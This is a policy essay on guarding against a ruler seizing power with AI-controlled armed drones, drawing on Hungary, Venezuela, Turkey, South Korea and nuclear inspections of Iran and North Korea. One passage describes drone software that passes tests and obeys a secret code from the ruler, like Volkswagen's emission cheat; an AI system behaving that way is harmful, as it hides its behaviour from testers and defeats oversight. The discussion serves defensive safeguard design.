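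All of this was public. In January 2012, *Towards an illiberal democracy* (Halmai, 2012) described how the new constitution undermined the independence of the constitutional court, the central bank and the media. The European Union's top court ruled against the early retirements that November, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. The EU did not begin withholding large sums over corruption and the rule of law until 2022.

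Hungarians voted Orbán out on 12 April 2026, after 16 years in power. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that with nearly all votes counted, Péter Magyar's TISZA party had 53 per cent of the vote and a two-thirds majority in parliament, and that Orbán congratulated him. The response was extremely slow, but it did come, through an election whose result Orbán accepted. A ruler with an unchecked force could refuse to accept defeat.

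Hugo Chávez's opponents in Venezuela tried many ways to stop him, often at the wrong time. He took office in 1999 and had a new constitution within the year. In April 2002 a military coup removed him for two days before it collapsed. A strike that began that December shut down much of the oil industry for two months, and he fired about 18,000 oil workers in response. In 2004 his allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat. When the opposition won the legislature in 2015, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, the enlarged court blocked its laws.

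In Turkey, voters gave Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's opponents a chance in June 2015, when his party lost its majority in parliament. The other parties couldn't agree on a government, and his party won the majority back in November. In July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, which failed. Erdoğan used the emergency that followed to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 he narrowly won a referendum that gave the presidency much greater powers.

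Opponents in these three countries had years to act and usually knew what was happening, but they seldom agreed on which step to resist.

### Why small steps meet less resistance

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, much like the one officers face in a coup. A ruler can survive the anger of one group but not of all groups together.

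A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two groups, and the ruler falls only if both resist. Each group loses 3 if the ruler gets away with a violation, and a group that resists loses 1 regardless of the outcome. If one group thinks the other will resist with probability *q*, it expects to lose 1 + 3(1 − *q*) by resisting and 3 by staying quiet. It therefore resists if *q* is above 1/3.

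Suppose the ruler takes the same 3 in six steps of 0.5. A group loses at least 1 by resisting any single step and 0.5 by accepting it, so neither group resists, even if it is certain the other would join in. A group that looked ahead might fight the first step to prevent the other five, but it would have to believe that the other group also saw six steps coming. The ruler can make resistance harder still by harming one group at a time, so that the other has nothing to lose yet.

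Weingast concludes that limits on a ruler last only if obeying them is in the ruler's interest, for example when the ruler expects people to unite against a breach. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022) uses the example of England's Bill of Rights, which set out what the crown could not do, so people could recognise a violation and agree that it was one.

Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply a similar idea to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, each official can better predict whether the others will go along with an illegal order. This fits what happened in Seoul, where Colonel Kim and the military lawyers had no time to organise but could each appeal to rules that their colleagues also knew.

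### Is a missing check a violation?

Leaving the authorization check out of a new drone seems much closer to one of the six small steps than to soldiers at a parliament's windows. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that under current law it might even be completely legal to program military robots just to follow the head of state's instructions.

A law could make leaving out the authorization check a plain violation, but only if ordinary people could tell whether the ruler had broken it. Experts would argue over what "adequate human control" requires, whereas a television reporter can explain "No armed drone may arm without three of the five signatures" in one sentence.

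The law should also allow no exceptions, however small. If it let the ministry keep 50 test drones without the check, the ruler could ask for 100 the next year and 300 the year after. No single increase would be worth a constitutional crisis, but 300 drones might be enough for a coup. Engineers don't need such an exception, because they can test drones with practice keys.

Publicity matters as much as wording. Forethought suggests a public tracker of executive orders, emergency declarations and government purchases of AI. That would help journalists and campaigners, but people can coordinate only around something they know others have seen too. A yearly public test would do more to create that shared knowledge. If inspectors sent an unsigned order to ten randomly chosen drones on live television and one armed itself, viewers would see the failure at the same moment and know that others had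 seen it.

The law could also require a specific response, for example that all drone deliveries stop that day and parliament meet within 48 hours. Opponents would then only have to agree on the facts. South Korea's Assembly set a limit of this sort in July 2025, when it voted to bar the security forces from entering its building without the Speaker's permission.

During a war, the ruler could ask to suspend the law's signature rule until the fighting ended, and many people would sincerely agree. The violation would then no longer be obvious, because half the country would not consider it one.

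### Who could act, and how fast

| Who acted | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A South Korean colonel, 2024 | Refused to clear the helicopters | 19 minutes after the declaration |
| South Korea's legislature, 2024 | Voted to end martial law | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| German strikers and civil servants, 1920 | Helped to defeat the Kapp Putsch, a military coup in Berlin | About 4 days |
| South Korea's legislature, 2024 | Suspended the president | 11 days |
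| Venezuelan oil workers, 2002–03 | Went on strike, but failed to remove Chávez | 2 months |
| South Korea's Constitutional Court, 2025 | Removed the president | 4 months |
| Hungary's voters, 2026 | Voted Orbán out | 16 years |

The fastest successes all came after somebody had openly tried to seize power. Soldiers can refuse only the orders they receive, and a ruler who is still building drones doesn't need to order them to do anything. Officers who acted against the ruler at that stage would be staging a coup themselves. Strikers and protesters also need a clear event to respond to, such as the troops that Berlin's strikers could see in the streets. It is much harder to organise a strike over a delivery of drones with different software.

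Strikes may also become less effective. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that returned power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He added that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs.

Foreign states can act at almost any speed. French troops restored Gabon's president in two days in 1964, while the EU took more than a decade to start withholding large sums from Hungary. Foreign states may also choose not to act, so a country designing a safeguard can't count on them.

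That leaves the legislature and the courts to stop a rebuild before anyone uses the weapons. In the invented country, suppose the inspectors find that new drones lack the check. If the ruler has no majority in parliament and impeachment brings immediate suspension, parliament might need a month to suspend the ruler, including two or three weeks to confirm the finding. If a court has to rule first, four to six months is more realistic. If the ruler's party controls parliament, opponents may have to wait for the next election.

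Under these estimates, an eight-month rebuild looks less hopeless for opponents than it did in the earlier example, which assumed a response time of twelve months. If *R* is one month, opponents can discover the rebuild as late as month 7 and still respond in time. If *R* is six months, they have to discover it by month 2. If they have to wait two years for an election, or if the factory can build the whole force in three weeks, no discovery is early enough.

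### A year's warning of a bomb

Governments have used delay as a safeguard before. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One of the main American aims was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

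Officials chose a year because inspectors would need time to detect a breakout, and governments would need time to confirm it, try diplomacy and sanctions, and prepare an attack if those failed. The exact figure also depended on bargaining. In 2014 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told senators that even six to twelve months would be a significant improvement.

The calculation uses separative work units, which measure the work of enrichment. Starting from natural uranium, it takes roughly 5,400 units to make weapons-grade uranium containing about 25 kg of uranium-235. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which each do about 0.9 units a year, or about 4,550 in total. At that rate, enriching enough for one bomb takes 14 months. Iran could also keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, which would save about 900 units and cut the time to about 12 months. Official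 estimates used more detailed models. The deal limited both the machines and the stockpile because both affect how long enrichment takes.

Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb itself, which would take longer. It assumes Iran would use the plants inspectors could see. The limits were also temporary, and President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years the breakout time might shrink almost to zero.

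The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them one at a time. It passed the cap on its uranium stockpile and the 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment in July 2019, then enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, almost six years after the first breach.

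The nuclear deal's designers had prepared for a rush to build a bomb, but Iran moved in steps, most of which it announced. No step was alarming enough to bring an immediate attack, but together they eliminated nearly all the warning time. American intelligence agencies still judged in early 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, so the steps may have been partly for bargaining. A ruler could get around a limit on drones the same way, by expanding the factory's capacity a little each year and ordering drones without the authorization check only once they could be built before opponents could respond.

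The time opponents need to respond is still a sensible basis for a production limit. If opponents in the invented country need two months to discover a rebuild and six more to stop it, building 3,000 drones must take more than eight months. The factory would then have to make fewer than 375 a month, and somebody would have to enforce that limit.

### What the ruler does with the time

A longer delay also gives the ruler more time to get rid of opponents. Turkey's judicial authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges within a day of the failed coup in 2016. Chávez's dismissals left fewer people in the oil industry who might strike again. Sometimes a ruler only has to wait for officials to leave office. Two of the eight judges who removed Yoon were due to retire two weeks after the ruling, and Hong notes that the court had to decide while it still had a quorum.

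The authorization check is also vulnerable to delay, since the ruler of the invented country needs only one more signature. Suppose the judge and the inspector serve six-year terms that end at random times, and the ruler picks their successors. The chance that at least one of the two posts falls vacant is about 21 per cent over eight months and 56 per cent over two years. Slowing the factory down could therefore give the ruler time to get the third signature before the new drones were ready, making the rebuild unnecessary.

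This objection identifies a drawback of delay, but delay is still useful. Without the check, a ruler could use the existing drones at once, before or after a purge. The purge can also alert people who ignored the drones, because sacking a judge is easier to understand than changing software. The constitution can also bar the ruler from appointing signatories, or keep departing signatories in office until parliament approves their replacements.

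The number of people a ruler must rely on also matters. Yoon had eight months to put reliable people in charge, and he replaced his defence minister. But he couldn't replace every colonel who might stall, and he probably didn't know which ones would. If an authorization check has five signatories, a ruler has only five people to worry about and knows who they are.

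## Can the requirement be attached to the making of weapons?

If the next weapon could be built without the authorization check, a law could require approval for building weapons as well as for using them. A ruler who wanted drones without the check would then have to break that law at the factory, before the drones existed.

Davidson and colleagues propose a rule against a secret build-out that comes close to attaching the requirement to the making of weapons. The legislature and the executive would both help oversee weapons development, including the government's own projects. Overseers would watch factories most closely and judge each one by what it could make, whatever its owner says it is for. A plant that builds delivery drones would count if it could quickly and quietly switch to armed ones.

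Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that limits on automated armies must come with a way to stop any attempt to break them, not just a way to detect it. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience in detecting attempts to break nuclear limits, but no power to stop them.

### Budgets, inspectors, registers and tests

Legislatures have controlled the size of armies for centuries. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. For drones, a parliament could approve each programme by name, with a maximum number, and release the money in stages. The ministry might get money for the first 100 drones and no more until inspectors had reported on them.

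But a ruler can look for money elsewhere. After Congress cut off military aid to Nicaragua's Contra rebels in 1984, members of President Reagan's staff kept them supplied, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran that stayed secret until a Lebanese magazine exposed them in 1986. The ruler of the invented country needs much less money, since 3,000 drones at $500 each cost $1.5 million.

Inspectors could work at the factories. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose canister was large enough to hide a banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine to look inside the canisters as they left. Inspectors at a drone factory could count crates, but an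 X-ray wouldn't show them whether the software requires signatures.

A register would list every armed drone with its serial number, factory, date and depot. It could also hold a fingerprint of the drone's software, a short code calculated from the program that changes if anyone alters the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to a legally responsible person or organisation. The main advantage is that a register would make any unlisted armed drone illegal, whatever software it runs. A soldier who found one wouldn't need to understand its code to know that something was wrong.

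Finally, the law could forbid the army to accept drones until an independent body had tested a sample of them. If 300 of 3,000 new drones lacked the authorization check, testers who sent unsigned orders to 29 drones chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that lacked it. If only 30 lacked it, they would need to test nearly 300 for the same chance.

Software can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during the test, and American regulators took about seven years to announce the cheating. A drone could require signatures from everyone until it received a private code from the ruler. Testers would therefore have to read the source code, build the program themselves and check that its fingerprint matches that of the software on the finished drones.

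The ruler must not choose who tests the weapons. The Pentagon's own weapons reviews, which the Senate panel's 2026 draft would write into law, don't meet this requirement because the reviewers answer to the president. Forethought wants Congress's audit office to have more capacity to audit military AI. That office is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them.

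Shulman's model is the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties. In 2025, however, the president removed one commissioner, others left, and the commission no longer had enough members to make enforcement decisions. A drone law could address this by stopping deliveries whenever the testing body can't meet, so a ruler who removed its members would also lose their own supply of drones. But then an opposition party could stop the army's drone deliveries during a war by withdrawing its members from the body.

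### How inspectors account for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs the most developed system of production controls. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

Its basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 540 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for:

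material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

The missing 10 kg may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong, so inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than such errors can explain. They worry most about a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

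Inspectors use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. Neither can keep a determined government out of a storeroom, but a broken seal shows that somebody has been inside.

Inspectors also have to detect a loss quickly. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, sets out the principle that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

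In the model of the race, this standard would be too weak. If *D* is as long as *B*, opponents learn of the rebuild as the ruler finishes it, and have no time left for *R*. The American negotiators who wanted a one-year breakout time for Iran were trying to allow time for a response as well as for detection. A drone inspectorate would also have to allow time for both.

### Why drones are harder to count

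| | Highly enriched uranium | Small armed drones | Drone software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Perhaps 300 drones | One copy |
| Where people make it | A few large plants | Hundreds of factories and workshops | Any computer |
| What is missing after a diversion | Measurable weight | Some motors and batteries | Nothing |
| Physical traces | Radioactive particles that last for years | Few | None |

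Inspectors could try comparing the parts a factory buys with the drones it delivers. A factory that delivers 3,000 four-motor drones should have used 12,000 motors. If it bought 12,600, it could have built 150 more drones, but the manager can say that 5 per cent of the motors were faulty. The ruler can also buy motors through a toy company that no inspector visits.

Davidson and colleagues' rule about what a factory could produce would close part of this gap, but it would require a much larger inspectorate. Ukraine alone has 160 or more makers of FPV drones, equal to about an eighth of the number of sites the IAEA checked worldwide. Inspection would be easier in a country with only one or two drone factories.

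Software can't be accounted for the way uranium is, because copying a program takes nothing away from the original. A ruler could let 3,000 drones pass every test and then load different software onto them in the depots. That would remove the authorization check after the drones were built rather than leave it out from the start, so the country would still need its defences against tampering.

Even with uranium, a perfect count at declared sites can miss undeclared ones, as it did in Iraq. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and said it therefore couldn't determine whether the material was still outside the agency's control. A drone register would have the same limit, since it would list only the drones reported to it.

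### The inspectors leave North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted fuller inspections in 1992. The accounting worked well. Inspectors found discrepancies suggesting that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. When the IAEA demanded special inspections in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it later suspended the decision. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor in May 1994.

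That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the freeze lasted eight years. According to an IAEA account, 15 cameras watched the plants around the clock, and inspectors working in pairs could carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the plants. Nine days later it cut most of the seals at the reactor, according to the IAEA (2002). Officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. The inspectors took the cut seals and the video recordings when they left at the end of the month. On 6 January the agency's board deplored their removal "in the strongest terms" and demanded that North Korea let them resume their work. PBS (2003) reported that the agency's chief also threatened to go to the Security Council. On 10 January North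 Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after the inspectors left. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

Discovery was therefore immediate, and governments had almost four years to respond, but North Korea still built the weapon. China was reluctant to punish its neighbour, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. The Independent reported that American officials also believed North Korea might already have several warheads, which made an attack more dangerous. Inspectors returned in July 2007, when North Korea shut the plants again. According to the IAEA chronology, the inspectors had to leave again in April 2009, and North Korea held another test the following month.

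The freeze did keep the plutonium at Yongbyon under seal for eight years. But North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant with what looked like 2,000 centrifuges.

Attacking a programme can leave inspectors knowing less about it. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from the first day of the bombing. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can't establish how much there is now or where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared another enrichment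 plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it. Opponents who raided a suspect drone factory might similarly lose track of the drones that had already left.

### If the ruler can ignore one rule, why not the next?

North Korea's behaviour supports an objection to production controls. A ruler who can ignore a rule about using weapons can also ignore a rule about making them, and then a rule that protects the inspectors. Every rule needs somebody to enforce it, and the ruler commands the police. Shulman's condition has the same problem, because a ruler could also try to replace whatever system is supposed to stop violations.

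The objection is partly right, because no rule enforces itself. The same could be said of elections and courts, yet many rulers obey those because they expect other people to act if they don't. Shulman himself says that democracies avoid coups when the competing factions expect to do better by following the rules. Enforcement ultimately depends on people who are willing to act, and a ruler's chances of getting away with breaking the rules depend on who those people are and when the ruler has to face them.

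A production rule makes the ruler face soldiers who might refuse before the unchecked force is ready. Once it is ready, their refusal may not matter. In the first month of a rebuild, the ruler has no such force, and somebody has to order human guards to keep the inspectors out of the factory. Those guards and the officers above them can refuse.

A production rule also increases the number of people involved in leaving out the check. Without the rule, about 30 programmers and testers have to know that the check is missing. With it, the ruler must also deceive or win over the inspectors, the independent testers and the officials who keep the register. If the ruler has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with each of these three groups, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting past all three is about 22 per cent. If one loyal majority in parliament appoints all three, the outcomes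 aren't independent, and the chance could be close to 60 per cent.

The rule also makes the violation easier to see. A missing signature module takes some explaining, but anybody can understand that the government has locked inspectors out of a weapons factory. Because the rule would make building the drones illegal, engineers would have a clear wrong to report, and an AI system trained to follow the law would have a reason to refuse.

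This reply fails against a ruler who can change the law. Fidesz had a majority that let it rewrite Hungary's constitution by itself, so it could also have repealed a production rule, without having to remove anyone from a factory.

It also fails if the force is small or the factory is fast. After the inspectors left, North Korea still had to extract its plutonium and make a working bomb, but a drone factory with parts in stock only has to keep running. A factory making 5,500 drones a month, the Russian rate in early 2026, could make 300 in less than two days, before parliament could decide how to respond to the inspectors' expulsion. A limit on the factory's capacity would help, but only if the country imposed it before anyone built a factory that large.

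Acting earlier also doesn't help much if machines have already replaced the guards and the police. If those machines obey only the ruler, nobody at the factory gate can refuse the ruler's orders. If they carry an authorization check, neither the ruler nor the people defending the inspectors can use them without signatures. A production rule would therefore be much more useful if a country adopted it while its soldiers and police were still mostly human.
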